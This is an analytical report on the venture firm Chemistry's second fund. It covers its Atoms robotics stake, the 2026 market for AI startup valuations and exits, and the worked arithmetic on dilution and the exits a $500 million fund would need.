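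In January 2025 the partners published a note on what they wanted to back. F4 Fund's summary of it lists developer platforms, voice agents, financial technology, AI infrastructure, ways of earning money from content, data that competitors can't easily copy, and new consumer products. Assort Health fits the interest in voice agents, and Datacurve the interest in data. The partners broadly followed their plan, though the themes are so wide that most AI software startups would match one of them. The summary mentions neither robots nor drug discovery. Less than two years later, both fields were among the firm's main interests, so the partners have had little time to learn either one, at least as investors.

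### Atoms

Atoms is the one large exception to the first fund's record of investing in software, and its history is unusual for a company in an early-stage fund. It grew out of City Storage Systems, which Travis Kalanick founded in 2016, according to SiliconANGLE's *Travis Kalanick’s industrial automation startup Atoms raises $1.7B in funding* (2026). That company's main business was CloudKitchens, which operates "ghost kitchens", buildings with more than 20 separate kitchens where restaurants cook only for delivery. *Travis Kalanick sees benefits of being in stealth mode for 8 years* (Ma, 2026) describes an interview in which Kalanick said he wanted to make delivered meals nearly as cheap as groceries. Uber's shareholders had forced him out as chief executive in 2017, and he kept the new company so quiet that thousands of employees could not name it on their LinkedIn profiles.

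CloudKitchens was quiet but well funded. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund put in $400 million in 2019, and the company raised a further $850 million in equity and debt at a $15 billion valuation in November 2021, according to Sacra's *CloudKitchens*. The pandemic had made investors very enthusiastic about delivery-only kitchens. Tenants later left and sites closed across the industry, according to Restaurant Technology News' *Atoms Raises $1.7 Billion to Bring CloudKitchens, Restaurant Software and Robotics* (2026).

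In March 2026 Kalanick relaunched the group as Atoms, a robotics company for food, mining and transport. It makes or is developing machines for particular jobs:

- The Bowl Builder, from a unit called Lab37, assembles meals. Workers load prepared ingredients into dispensers, and the machine fills, bags and labels up to 200 bowls an hour, weighing and photographing each portion.
- Pronto, which Atoms acquired in March, makes trucks drive themselves around mines and quarries. An operator drives a route once, the software learns it, and staff can then send trucks along it from a phone. The system fits existing trucks from several manufacturers.
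- Atoms Transport is working on what the company calls a wheelbase for robots, about which it has said very little.

Sacra's *Atoms* shows how much of the company's business lies outside robotics. CloudKitchens earns rent and a share of orders, and Otter, its restaurant software, has more than 275,000 restaurant customers. *Uber put $100m into Kalanick's Atoms, which hired Levandowski* (Popa, 2026) reports that Atoms called itself "an industrial software company" while denying a *Financial Times* report that it was developing robotaxis under Anthony Levandowski, the engineer who started Pronto. Atoms said it had no plans to enter that market but added that Uber might use its technology for ridesharing. Its investors may therefore have different views of what kind of business they own.

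In *Travis is Back*, Horowitz and Danco (2026) explain the reasoning of Andreessen Horowitz, which led the July round. They expect robots to do most menial physical work within a generation and think specialized machines suit most of these jobs far better than humanoids do. Brooks and Ken Goldberg similarly expect specialized machines to support useful businesses long before general ones do. Chemistry's only known robotics investment therefore fits the more cautious view, even though Shen talks about embodied AGI.

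Atoms still has to show that it can sell robots in large numbers. Sacra reports that an agreement with Heidelberg Materials, a cement producer, is moving toward more than 100 Pronto trucks across over a dozen sites. Komatsu, which builds its own mining trucks, put its thousandth large autonomous truck into service in April 2026, and the Chinese company EACON reports delivering more than 3,000. In food, Chef Robotics has served 100 million portions with a fleet of nearly 100 robots. The Next Web's *Travis Kalanick raised $1.7B for his robotics comeback, and Uber chipped in* described Atoms as having few industrial robots deployed at scale.

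#### When Chemistry invested

Accounts differ on whether Chemistry bought its shares in Atoms in the July 2026 round or before it. Investing.com's *Kalanick’s Atoms raises $1.7B in a16z-led round for industrial AI* (2026) names Chemistry among the round's equity investors, along with Bain Capital, Fifth Wall, A*, K5 Global, Abstract, SV Angel, Alpha Square Group and Uber. Caproasia's *United States Industrial AI Startup Atoms Raised $1.7 billion* (2026) names the same firms. Sacra lists Chemistry as an earlier backer, but its list of earlier backers consists of all nine of these investors plus the Saudi fund and Microsoft, which suggests that it merged the July investors with the earlier ones.

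Chemistry raised its first fund in October 2024, so that fund can't have taken part in the 2019 and 2021 financings. No public information rules out a private share purchase in the following 21 months, but the July round is the only investment supported by good evidence.

#### What it shows about choosing robotics startups

By July 2026 Atoms was ten years old and had thousands of employees and a famous founder. An investor who backs a young robotics startup has to judge whether a few engineers with a prototype can build a machine that works, find buyers for it and make it at a reasonable cost. With Atoms, Chemistry could look at a decade of operations and at Kalanick's record at Uber. It also relied on the lead investor, Andreessen Horowitz, to negotiate the price. Andreessen Horowitz took a board seat for Ben Horowitz and, according to one of its partners, wrote the largest check in its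 history.

The investment is better evidence that Chemistry can get into competitive rounds, since many firms would have liked to join this one. Shen's years as a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz may have helped. Such access is valuable in venture capital, but it is most useful in rounds that everyone already wants to join, where early investors rarely get a low price.

Chemistry's stake is probably small. Atoms has not disclosed its valuation, so suppose that it was worth $15 billion including the new money, the same as CloudKitchens in 2021, and that Chemistry invested $30 million, the largest commitment the firm describes. Chemistry would then own

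$$\frac{30}{15{,}000} = 0.2\%.$$

Atoms would have to be worth $175 billion for that stake to return the whole $350 million fund, even with no further dilution. The Next Web reports that one investor expects Atoms to be worth a trillion dollars within a decade, which would make the stake worth $2 billion. Shen's new definition of early stage allows an investment like this if she believes such forecasts, but Atoms was far past the seed and Series A rounds covered by the older definition.

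### How far the partners' skill carries over

The partners can reasonably say that much of an investor's work is the same in any field. Investors have to judge founders, negotiate terms, help recruit executives and find early customers. F4 Fund's profile emphasizes the help Chemistry's founders give with sales and on boards. A robotics startup needs that help, perhaps more than a software company does, because engineers who can build a good robot arm may have no experience selling to warehouses.

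The partners will find it harder to judge whether a product can work than they would in software. A software startup can often put a rough version of an AI note-taker in front of users within weeks, and an investor can see how many keep using it. A robot can perform very well in a demonstration and then fail too often to be worth buying, and a drug company may not learn whether its molecule helps patients until years after the Series A. Investors used to quick feedback from customers will have much less of it, and may be tempted to rely on what other investors are paying.

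Goldberg, the Chemistry partner, has presumably learned a good deal from Datacurve about what AI developers pay for data and how a startup can collect it. Some of that experience might carry over to robotics, where companies need training data even more urgently. But a programmer can produce a coding example at home on an ordinary computer, while most robot data requires a machine, an operator and real objects, so a business that collects it may be more like a factory than like Datacurve.

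Chemistry's team has some relevant knowledge. Ivory Tang, whom F4 Fund lists as an entrepreneur in residence, did robotics research at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. Bohan Lou, now a partner, was a product manager at Lyft and at Tome, a software startup. F4 Fund's July 2026 profile describes nobody with a background in drug development. The firm could fill that gap by hiring a specialist, as Kevin Ryan may do at AlleyCorp, or by investing alongside one. The first fund provides fair evidence of how well Chemistry invests in applied AI, a little evidence for computing, and almost none for biology.

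### Valuations and cash

Even in software, a fund can choose a good company and still not earn a good return. A later funding round at a higher price raises the fund's TVPI but not its DPI, and the paper gain can disappear.

Suppose Chemistry pays $12 million for 20% of a startup. A year later, new investors put in $60 million for their own 20%, at a post-money valuation of $300 million. Dilution reduces Chemistry's stake to 16%, which is worth $48 million at the new price, or four times the investment. Then growth slows and the company sells for $100 million. The later investors use their right to get their money back first and take $60 million. Chemistry's share of the remaining $40 million would be only $8 million, so it takes back its $12 million instead. Chemistry makes no gain, despite the earlier fourfold gain on paper and a sale price well above the $60 million the company was worth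 when Chemistry invested.

CloudKitchens shows how long a paper value can go untested. Sacra still listed the company at $15 billion for 2025, four years after the round that set the price and after much of the industry had struggled. The July 2026 round must have priced the combined business, but Atoms kept that price private, so outsiders can't tell whether the 2021 investors have gained or lost money.

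For the same reason, a high valuation for Decagon or Granola would not by itself show how well Chemistry has done. Its gain depends on when it invested, at what price and how much it owns. A firm that invested in a late round could own a small share of a valuable company and earn little from it.

The first fund's results are not public. Neither Garfinkle nor HedgeCo gives a TVPI or a DPI, and neither mentions a sale of a first-fund company. Venture Capital Journal named the Alaska Retirement Management Board as an LP in the first fund. Public pension boards often publish the returns of private funds they hold, so the board's reports are a likely place for the figures to appear.

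## The market for early stakes in AI companies in 2026

Chemistry's second fund will buy shares in a market that has become much more expensive since the firm started. US startups raised $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to NVCA, the venture industry's trade association. That is about 44% more than in all of 2021, the previous record year. AI companies took almost 83% of the money, as Didymus reported in *AI takes 83% of US venture investment* (2026). Most of it went into rounds far too large for a $500 million fund to lead.

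### Where the money went

Startups raised $267.2 billion in the first quarter, according to the *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a survey by NVCA and the data company PitchBook. Five deals, for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and Databricks, accounted for 73% of that total, according to Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026), a Chinese review of the year's venture investment.

The *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026) counted $412.7 billion in venture rounds in the first half of 2026. Rounds of $100 million or more, known as megadeals, made up 87.5% of that total. The share going to smaller rounds fell from 43.8% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026.

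The amount ordinary startups raise has hardly changed. Applying those shares to the yearly totals gives about $94 billion for smaller rounds in 2024 and $106 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026, smaller rounds brought in $51.4 billion, a pace of about $103 billion a year. The giant AI rounds seem to have added to total funding without reducing what ordinary startups raise.

Chemistry also has more startups to choose from. In December 2025, *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* (Stanford, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) predicted a surge in early-stage deals. An estimated 5,674 companies raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, a pace that would set a full-year record. AI tools have made software cheaper to build, so a small team can get further before it needs an investor.

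The best-known young companies can raise more in one round than Chemistry has in its whole fund. AlleyWatch's *The August 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026) lists a $1.1 billion Series A for River AI, more than twice the size of the fund. The largest firms also compete for ordinary early rounds. In the second quarter, Andreessen Horowitz made 32 investments at the seed stage or earlier and 31 at Series A or B. That is about twice as many investments as Chemistry made in two years.

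### What an early stake costs

The table gives the median pre-money valuations that Stanford and colleagues found, in millions of dollars. The 2026 figures cover the first half of the year.

| Round | All companies, 2025 | All companies, 2026 | Rise since 2021 | AI companies, 2026 | Other companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 48.5 | 64.0 | 89.9% | 83.0 | 44.0 |
| Series B | 141.5 | 188.3 | 83.3% | 267.0 | 134.0 |
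| Series C | 296.0 | 546.0 | 95% | 648.0 | 397.6 |

Seed valuations have risen even more, to over twice their 2021 level. AI companies made up about 43% of deals in both 2025 and 2026, so the latest increase is probably not just due to more AI companies in the sample.

Rounds have grown along with valuations. The median Series A was $14 million in 2025 and $19.4 million in the first half of 2026. Combining the medians gives a rough idea of the stake that investors buy between them in a typical round:

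$$\text{2025: } \frac{14}{48.5+14} = 22.4\% \qquad \text{2026: } \frac{19.4}{64+19.4} = 23.3\%$$

Founders are therefore selling about the same share of their companies as before, and investors are paying nearly 40% more for it. An investor who still put in $14 million would get 16.8% of the typical 2026 company. Assuming equal dilution, that company would have to sell for about a third more than its 2025 equivalent for the investor to earn the same multiple.

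Chemistry can afford the median Series A, but AI companies cost more than the median. A 20% stake at the typical AI valuation would take a check of nearly $21 million, and the fund can invest an average of less than $17 million per company. Companies outside AI are about half as expensive at Series A, but that is unlikely to help Chemistry much, because everything it plans to back involves AI. PitchBook lists the defense companies Anduril and Shield AI under both robotics and AI, so robot startups that use AI probably fall in the more expensive group.

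These prices make sense mostly if Shen is right that outcomes have become bigger. The price of a typical Series A has nearly doubled since 2021, so exits would have to grow by about as much for investors to match the returns they would have made at 2021 prices. A few exits have grown far more. SpaceX, for example, has agreed to buy Cursor, a four-year-old coding startup, for $60 billion. But one such sale doesn't make the median startup worth twice as much, and prices in 2021 were already so high that many investors came to regret paying them.

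Stanford and colleagues make a similar point about AI as a whole. In 2021, low interest rates raised valuations broadly, but now the main cause is the expectation that AI companies will grow very fast. Investors then price smaller companies by comparison with the largest AI valuations. Even if AI meets those expectations, the analysts expect a few companies to produce most of the returns, so investors who pay high prices for a wide range of companies will lose money on many of them. This is a serious problem for a fund of about 30 companies, because high prices will make a mediocre result worse if none of them succeeds on the scale of Cursor. If one does, it will hardly matter whether Chemistry invested in it at a valuation of $60 million or $80 million.

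Rising prices help Chemistry's first fund on paper, but the second fund has to buy at those higher prices. In the first half of 2026, the median AI company raising a new round was valued at 2.2 times its previous round's valuation, up from 1.9 times in 2025. The median for other companies was 1.6 times. Chemistry made most of its known investments before or during this rise, so its first fund may look good for reasons that have little to do with the partners' choices.

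### Why Chemistry could raise money when most new firms couldn't

US venture funds raised $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025, but the money went to only 405 funds, compared with 907 the year before. Andreessen Horowitz ($14.2 billion), Founders Fund ($10.6 billion) and Thrive Capital ($10 billion) raised 48.1% of the total. A firm with that much money can easily afford to overpay for a seed or Series A stake, because the check is tiny compared with what it may later invest in the same company. Chemistry's strategy is mostly early checks, so it has less room to overpay.

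Experienced firms took 89% of the money, their largest share in a decade. First-time funds raised $3.4 billion through 53 funds, down from $19.4 billion through 479 funds in 2022. Investors show some of the same preference outside venture capital. Didymus (2026), in *Private capital fundraising nears fifth straight annual decline*, reports that almost four-fifths of the money going into private funds of all kinds worldwide now goes to funds of at least $1 billion.

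The main cause is a shortage of cash. LPs have received little back from the venture funds they already own, so they have less to commit and tend to give it to the managers they trust most. *Fund Managers Are the New Founders, Workflows Worth Automating* (Retterath, 2026) cites one manager's count of firms that started in 2021 or 2022. Over 900 of them raised a first fund, and roughly 200 of those had raised a second by early 2026. The count is secondhand, and some of the firms may still be raising money, but even allowing generously for those, Chemistry would be among the minority that raised a second fund.

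Many of the newer managers still raising money are either people who left well-regarded firms or experienced operators and investors, according to Stanford and colleagues. An ordinary new manager asks LPs to trust them for ten years with almost no track record, while Kurzweil, Shen and Goldberg could point to companies they had worked with at Bessemer, Andreessen Horowitz and Index. Some LPs may have already known them through those firms. Startup founders know them too, which helps a small firm get into rounds that have more willing investors than they need.

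Rick Zullo, who runs the early-stage firm Equal Ventures, says in an interview printed with the survey that he has never seen a market so divided between "haves and have-nots". Managers in demand close their funds very quickly, while others struggle even with good paper returns and some cash paid out. He says LPs now ask whether a manager will get into the best deals, as well as how the manager has done so far. A reputation from a famous firm may suggest that a manager will, but it's hard for an LP to tell how much of the manager's earlier access came from the firm.

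The speed of fundraising fits his description. The median venture fund that closed in the first half of 2026 took 6.4 months to raise, compared with 15.1 months in 2025, largely because slower firms had stopped raising or were still trying. Even if Chemistry was already well into its fundraising in July, as Everything Startups reported, it seems to have finished within a few months. Permanent Capital Ventures, another young firm, has also grown quickly on the strength of applied AI. It started investing in early 2024 and has raised $200 million for a second fund aimed at Series A companies, according to *Permanent Capital Ventures scales to $200m Fund II, two years after launch* (Didymus, 2026).

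*As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* (Robbins, 2026) reported on December 4 that newer managers had closed more funds in New York than in the Bay Area for the first time in 20 years. One likely reason is that giant AI rounds attract the largest investors to San Francisco, so newer managers face more competition there. Bay Area startups raised $98.6 billion in the second quarter, compared with $11.7 billion for New York startups. A new manager in New York may find it easier to explain to LPs why founders would choose a small firm. Chemistry's partners have chosen the Bay Area, the harder market, but they have worked there and many of the best AI startups are there.

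LPs commonly leave a manager who changes strategy without explaining why. AQVC, which invests in other venture funds, tends not to return in such cases, according to Retterath. This concern applies to Chemistry more than most because it raised its first fund for software and is now adding robots and biology. The partners have explained the change publicly, and enough investors accepted it for the firm to reach $500 million, though these may not be the original LPs.

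### Who gets the cash from the big exits

SpaceX went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 trillion and raised $75 billion, the largest public offering ever. It had already acquired xAI for $250 billion. Mainly because of these two deals, US venture exits in the first half of the year came to $2.19 trillion, more than in the previous six years combined.

Without them, the total would be roughly $240 billion, still a faster pace than in 2025, when exits totaled $284.1 billion for the full year. So conditions have improved somewhat for everyone else. But Stanford and colleagues think public markets have opened only narrowly, to companies in fields such as AI, space and crypto, and they found few notable acquisitions outside health care. The health care acquisitions are mildly encouraging for Chemistry's interest in drug discovery, though they don't show that buyers will pay more for drugs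 because AI helped to find them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have filed confidentially to go public, and each could be worth around a trillion dollars or more. In October, Huxiu reported that OpenAI had put off its offering until 2027. As of the summer, none of the next ten largest private companies had positioned itself to go public, according to the PitchBook analysts.

Lockup agreements usually stop early shareholders in these companies from selling for several months after a public offering, and the price can fall in the meantime. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, went public at a value of $34.3 billion. Its shares opened at more than double the offering price but later fell below it. Shares rose in the first year after only three of the ten largest US technology offerings before Cerebras and SpaceX.

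Companies that aren't ready to go public can leave investors stuck for much longer. At the end of 2025, 41% of unicorns, private companies worth at least $1 billion, had last raised money in 2022 or earlier, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), so their official valuations can be badly out of date. Investors can sell private shares to each other on the secondary market, where shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 trade at a 59.1% discount (Dina, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*, 2026). At that discount, a stake recorded at $50 million would sell for about $20 million. An investor who bought at the seed stage might still make a profit, but one who joined the 2021 round would have a large loss.

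Chemistry isn't known to own shares in SpaceX, OpenAI or Anthropic, so their public offerings would bring it no cash directly. The offerings could still return cash to Chemistry's limited partners, many of whom may hold SpaceX through other funds. But Chemistry has already raised its second fund, so any extra money they have for new commitments would matter more when it raises a third.

A better prospect is that these companies will buy startups. SpaceX is paying for Cursor entirely in its own shares, and OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same once investors can trade their shares. In a commentary printed with the PitchBook survey, J.P. Morgan reports strong demand for startups with proven AI products and data that others don't have. The bank earns fees from such deals, so it has reason to be optimistic. If it is right, a company like Datacurve would be easier for Chemistry to sell than a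 maker of warehouse robots. If the buyer paid in shares, Chemistry's return would depend on the buyer's stock price until it could sell them.

The timing may favor Chemistry's second fund, which will probably buy most of its companies between now and 2029 and sell them in the 2030s. What it pays for stakes over the next few years therefore matters more to it than exits in 2026. If SpaceX's shares fell sharply or OpenAI's offering went badly, early-stage prices would probably fall too. That would hurt the first fund, but the second would still have a lot of money to invest at lower prices, unless the partners had spent it as quickly as they spent the first fund's.

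## What a $500 million fund must earn

Chemistry has not published a target return, its fees or its carry, so an estimate of what the second fund must earn has to start from assumptions. The figures below assume that:

- the firm charges 2% of commitments a year for ten years, or $100 million in all;
- it doesn't reinvest money from early sales;
- its carry is 20%;
- it owns about 10% of each successful company at exit, for reasons given below.

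### From the whole fund to one stake

Fees leave $400 million to invest, or $13.3 million for each of 30 companies, including any follow-up checks. East Wind's *Tidal Waves in Venture Capital*, a newsletter post, makes the same deduction in a worked example of a $500 million Series A fund. LPs still pay in the full $500 million, so the companies must return 1.25 times what the fund invests for LPs to break even.

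Suppose Chemistry puts $15 million into a startup at a pre-money valuation of $64 million, the median for a Series A in the first half of 2026 according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026). If nobody else joins the round, Chemistry owns

$$\frac{15}{64+15} = 19.0\%.$$

Smaller investors usually do join. The median Series A was $19.4 million, and $15 million of that would buy 18%.

Now suppose the startup raises four more rounds before its exit and sells 15% of itself in each. Chemistry keeps 85% of its percentage every time, so it ends up with

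$$19.0\% \times 0.85^4 = 9.9\%.$$

The 15% assumption looks slightly pessimistic compared with recent prices. Dividing the median round size by the median post-money valuation gives dilution of 17.5% at Series B, 11.9% at Series C and 6.9% at Series D or later. Four rounds on those terms would leave Chemistry with about 12%. But startups also issue shares to employees, which dilutes investors further, so 10% is a reasonable stake to assume for a company that gets a $15 million first check.

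That figure is too high for the average company in the fund. Thirty checks of $15 million would cost $450 million, which is more than Chemistry can invest and would leave nothing for later rounds. East Wind's fund keeps half of its $400 million in reserve and writes first checks of $7 million. In its example, a company raises $10 million at a $40 million pre-money valuation, so $7 million buys 14%. In the median Series A of 2026, the same check would buy 8.4%, and four later rounds of 15% dilution each would reduce that stake to 4.4%.

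Reserves can prevent some of this. To keep its 19% through a median Series B and Series C, Chemistry would have to invest another $7.6 million and then $14.1 million, together more than its original check. It would then own 13.7% after two further rounds. The fund could afford that for a few companies, if the partners can tell by the Series B which ones deserve the money. An investor usually has the right to buy only enough of a later round to maintain its percentage, so it can't easily turn a small first stake into a large one.

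### What the exits must add up to

If the fund owns 10% of a company, that company has to sell for $5 billion to return the whole $500 million. A sale of that size would make it what Shen calls a "fund returner", but would only give LPs their money back.

To pay LPs a multiple $m$ of what they put in, a fund of size $F$ with 20% carry needs total proceeds of

$$P = F\left(1 + \frac{m-1}{0.8}\right).$$

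Tripling the LPs' money therefore takes $1.75 billion in proceeds, of which the firm keeps $250 million. With a 10% stake in each company, Chemistry would need its companies to sell for a combined $17.5 billion. The tenfold return that Garfinkle mentioned to the partners would take $6.125 billion in proceeds, or about $61 billion of exits. The table shows the same calculation for the first fund and for a $5 billion megafund, also assuming a 10% stake.

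| Fund size | One exit that returns the fund | Total exits for LPs to triple their money | Total exits for a tenfold return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350 million | $3.5 billion | $12.3 billion | $42.9 billion |
| $500 million | $5 billion | $17.5 billion | $61.3 billion |
| $5 billion | $50 billion | $175 billion | $612.5 billion |

Chemistry plans to make about as many investments from its second fund as it made from its first, so it has to find roughly one more $5 billion company in the same number of investments. It wouldn't need the extra company if its larger checks bought larger stakes. With 14.3% of each successful company instead of 10%, the $500 million fund could triple its LPs' money on $12.3 billion of exits, the same total the first fund needs. But the median Series A valuation rose by about a third between 2025 and 2026, so Chemistry may spend much of the extra money on stakes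 of the same size.

Three companies that sell for $5 billion each and one that sells for $2.5 billion would add up to $17.5 billion. So would about eight companies of typical size for startups that went public in the 2010s. The median market value of 166 such companies when they went public was about $2.3 billion, according to Founder Collective's *What's Good for Sovereign Wealth Funds Isn't Necessarily Good for Founders*. Few venture funds have eight public companies out of 30, so Chemistry would more likely need one or two very large successes.

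### Why robot companies may need to be worth more

The exits the fund needs depend heavily on the size of its stake. The next table shows the effect of changing the price, the stage and the number of later rounds, calculated with unrounded percentages.

| Investment | Stake at exit | One exit that returns the fund | Total exits to triple LPs' money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million at $64 million pre-money, then two rounds of 15% | 13.7% | $3.6 billion | $12.8 billion |
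| The same, then four rounds of 15% | 9.9% | $5.0 billion | $17.7 billion |
| $30 million in a median Series B, then three rounds of 15% | 8.1% | $6.2 billion | $21.7 billion |
| $15 million at the AI median of $83 million, then four rounds of 15% | 8.0% | $6.3 billion | $21.9 billion |
| $15 million at $64 million, then six rounds of 20% | 5.0% | $10.0 billion | $35.2 billion |

A software company that can soon cover its own costs may resemble the top row. A robot maker is more likely to resemble the bottom row, because it has to pay for parts, factories and repairs before customers have paid for many robots. If progress is slow, it also has to sell shares before the share price has risen much, so each round reduces earlier holders' stakes by more. In these examples, the robot maker has to be worth almost three times as much as the software company to return the same amount to the fund.

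This is an illustration, since there are no good figures for how much robotics investors are typically diluted. Hardware companies can also borrow instead of selling shares. But lenders made only 280 venture loans in the first half of 2026, compared with 1,119 in all of 2025, and most of the money went to a few large borrowers.

Databricks, a data software company, shows how heavy dilution can be. Andreessen Horowitz led its Series A at a $44 million post-money valuation and owned 24.9%, according to McCormick's *The Power Brokers*. The firm has invested in all twelve of the company's rounds, yet the newsletter startupstechvc puts its current stake at roughly 7% to 8%. The investment was still superb because Databricks was worth $134 billion at its last reported round, about 3,000 times its Series A valuation. Dilution matters much more for a company that ends up worth $3 billion.

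Raising large amounts of capital also hurts early investors when a company sells for a disappointing price. Suppose a robot maker raises $1.5 billion in total and then sells for the same amount. If all the investors use their right to take their money back first, Chemistry gets back the $15 million it invested instead of $75 million for its 5% stake.

Evidence on companies that start with huge rounds is discouraging so far. The venture firm Bison Ventures studied about 200 first rounds of at least $100 million from the past 15 years, according to Pipeline Road (2026). Only 20% of the companies had reached an exit, and about 1% of all of them had produced a return that justifies venture investing. Biotech companies have long raised large first rounds because they can't run even an early trial on $3 million. Their first investors have had a few strong results and many modest ones.

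The 1% will probably rise, since most of the companies have yet to exit and many are young. OpenAI's first-round investors could make 30 to 40 times their money at the valuations expected for its public offering. OpenAI and Anthropic would double the number of exceptional results in the set. Even then, the case for very large first rounds would rest on about four companies, two of which have not gone public.

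### The venture arrogance score

Josh Kopelman, a founder of the seed investor First Round Capital, judges fund sizes more bluntly with his "venture arrogance score", the share of all startup exits a fund would have to capture to reach its target. Sourcery's *Jack Altman Hits 100x Growth w/ Uncapped* summarizes the argument he made on Altman's podcast. If a firm wants a threefold return and expects to own 10% of its companies at exit, a very large fund needs very large exits, which are rare. Kopelman calls it arrogance to assume that a firm can manage far more money and still choose as well as before.

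The score for Chemistry can be worked out from PitchBook-NVCA's exit totals. US venture-backed companies produced $2.62 trillion of exits from 2016 through 2025, an average of $262 billion a year. Chemistry raised its two funds about two years apart, so it is fair to compare each fund with two years of exits:

$$\frac{17.5}{2 \times 262} = 3.3\%.$$

A tenfold return would require 11.7%. A $5 billion fund raised every two years would need 33% for a threefold return and 117% for a tenfold one, which is impossible at those exit levels.

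A 3.3% share is smaller than the megafund's but still large for 30 companies. More than 10,000 startups are on course to raise their first venture round in 2026. At that pace, 30 companies would be about 0.15% of the startups that raise a first round over two years, so Chemistry's would have to be worth some 22 times the average. Chemistry invests at Series A, a stage many of those startups will never reach, so its companies would have to beat the average at that stage by somewhat less.

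The score depends heavily on which years are counted. The 2021 boom contributed $865 billion in exits, a third of the ten-year total. Exits in the median year were only $167 billion, which would raise Chemistry's score to 5.2%. If exits stayed at the level of the first half of 2026, the score would fall to almost nothing, but most of that value came from SpaceX and xAI. Without those two, exits in the half-year were about $240 billion. If that pace continued for two years, Chemistry's score would be about 1.8% and the megafund's about 18%.

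Peter Walker, who runs research at Carta, whose record-keeping software many startups and venture funds use, raises two objections to this kind of arithmetic in *VC Math Is Not Broken It's Just Not One Asset Class Anymore* (2025). He says many funds hold their shares after a company goes public, so they can profit from growth that the exit figures miss. He also says the LPs in the largest funds don't expect to triple their money. They have billions to invest and would find it hard to manage dozens of small commitments. If a $5 billion fund only had to double their money, it would need $112.5 billion of exits, or 21% of the two-year average.

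Andreessen Horowitz rejects the assumption that future exits will resemble past ones. Torenberg (2026), who works for the firm, writes in *The Case for Scaling Venture* that about 150 companies a year now reach $100 million in revenue, up from about 15. A company with that much revenue can still be a poor investment if the price is too high. Kopelman's score for a megafund looks absurd at the exit levels of the past decade, but it would look tolerable if several companies a year became worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

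Torenberg expects very large firms and small specialists to do well and mid-sized firms to struggle. He argues that a mid-sized fund depends on backing the very biggest successes but can't offer founders as much as the largest firms do. The first point doesn't quite apply to Chemistry, which could triple its LPs' money without one of those successes if three or four of its companies were each worth about $5 billion. Competition for founders is a more serious problem, though Altman, who runs a $150 million fund himself, doubts that founders care whether a fund has $200 million or $7 billion. He thinks they choose a partner they like, a brand they trust, a team that can help and an acceptable price.

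### How rare the necessary companies are

Founder Collective's *$1B Funds Require Outcomes That Are Rarer Than You Think* counts the most valuable exits among roughly 100,000 venture-backed companies founded since 2000. About 450 passed $1 billion, fewer than 100 passed $10 billion, and about a dozen passed $100 billion. The five most valuable are worth more than the next 495 combined. Founder Collective is a small-fund investor and uses these numbers to argue for small funds, but few people dispute that exit values are extremely uneven.

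The median of the top 500 exits is $2.7 billion, so about 100 to 250 companies must be worth more than $5 billion, or 0.1% to 0.25% of the total. Thirty companies chosen at random would have only a 3% to 7% chance of including one. If each of Chemistry's companies were ten times as likely as the average to exceed $5 billion, the chance would be 26% to 53%. Even then, the most likely number of companies that return the whole fund would be zero or one.

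Ten times the average is plausible for a good Series A investor, because most of the 100,000 companies never had much chance of becoming large. The value added by the partners' judgment is harder to estimate. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) examines more than 8,000 startups that one early-stage firm considered. The firm had some skill, since the startups it backed did better than those it evaluated and turned down, which did better than those it never formally evaluated. But only 32% of the companies it backed went on to raise more than $10 million in venture capital, and only 13% raised more than $25 million, while the median Series B round alone is now $40 million.

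Investors can improve their odds of backing a unicorn by investing at higher valuations. Carta divided 5,700 startups that raised seed rounds between 2016 and 2020 into four equal groups by valuation, and reported in *Consensus Venture Capital Pushes Toward Extreme Outcomes* that the expensive ones became unicorns more often. Other investors' enthusiasm is evidently some guide to a startup's prospects. It may also help produce the result, since a startup that attracts money easily can survive longer and raise its next round at a higher price. But a fund that invests at a higher valuation gets a smaller stake for the same money, and the better odds have to make up for that.

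The historical odds may also be too low for companies starting now. In the second quarter of 2026, 945 private US companies were valued at $1 billion or more, over twice the number of exits above $1 billion that Founder Collective found in 25 years. Either large exits are about to become much more common, as Shen believes, or many of those valuations are too high.

Recent exits at least partly support the second explanation. Ten of the 15 unicorns that exited in the third quarter of 2026 did so below their latest private valuation, according to EconoTimes' *Most Unicorn Exit Valuations Were Below Latest Private Financing Valuations* (2026).

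### Fund size and past returns

Research on fund size usually starts with *Private Equity Performance* (2005), in which Steven Kaplan and Antoinette Schoar studied funds raised in the 1980s and 1990s. They found that returns rose with fund size up to a point and then fell. They also found that returns dropped after fundraising booms, mainly because new firms did badly, while established firms suffered much less. Chemistry is a young firm investing in a boom, though its partners have more experience than the founders of most young firms.

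More capital can lower returns for the whole industry too. *Life Cycle Cash Flows of Ventures* (Ouyang, Yu and Jagannathan, 2020) estimated how much value each dollar in a startup's first round created for investors. The average was positive, but it fell after 1999, following a change in the law that increased the supply of venture capital. Experienced investors also got smaller stakes. This resembles what Ryan and other small-fund investors fear today, but it concerns the total amount of money in the market and is weak evidence about the best size for one fund.

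Newer comparisons tend to favor small funds. Sourcery's *Carta's VC Fund Performance* reports that an earlier Carta study found small funds generally had better annual returns and a higher TVPI, because one or two successes can transform a small fund's returns. A startupstechvc comparison of several firms' funds found that many firms earned their highest multiples in earlier, smaller funds, and that larger funds took longer to pay out cash.

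Selection would partly produce both patterns. Small funds have more extreme results, good and bad, so the best of them will beat the best large funds even if the averages are equal. A firm usually becomes famous because one of its early funds did exceptionally well, so the early funds of famous firms will seem better than their later ones even if size made no difference. There is also a bias in the other direction. Firms whose first funds fail rarely raise a large one, so the managers of large funds are better than average to begin with.

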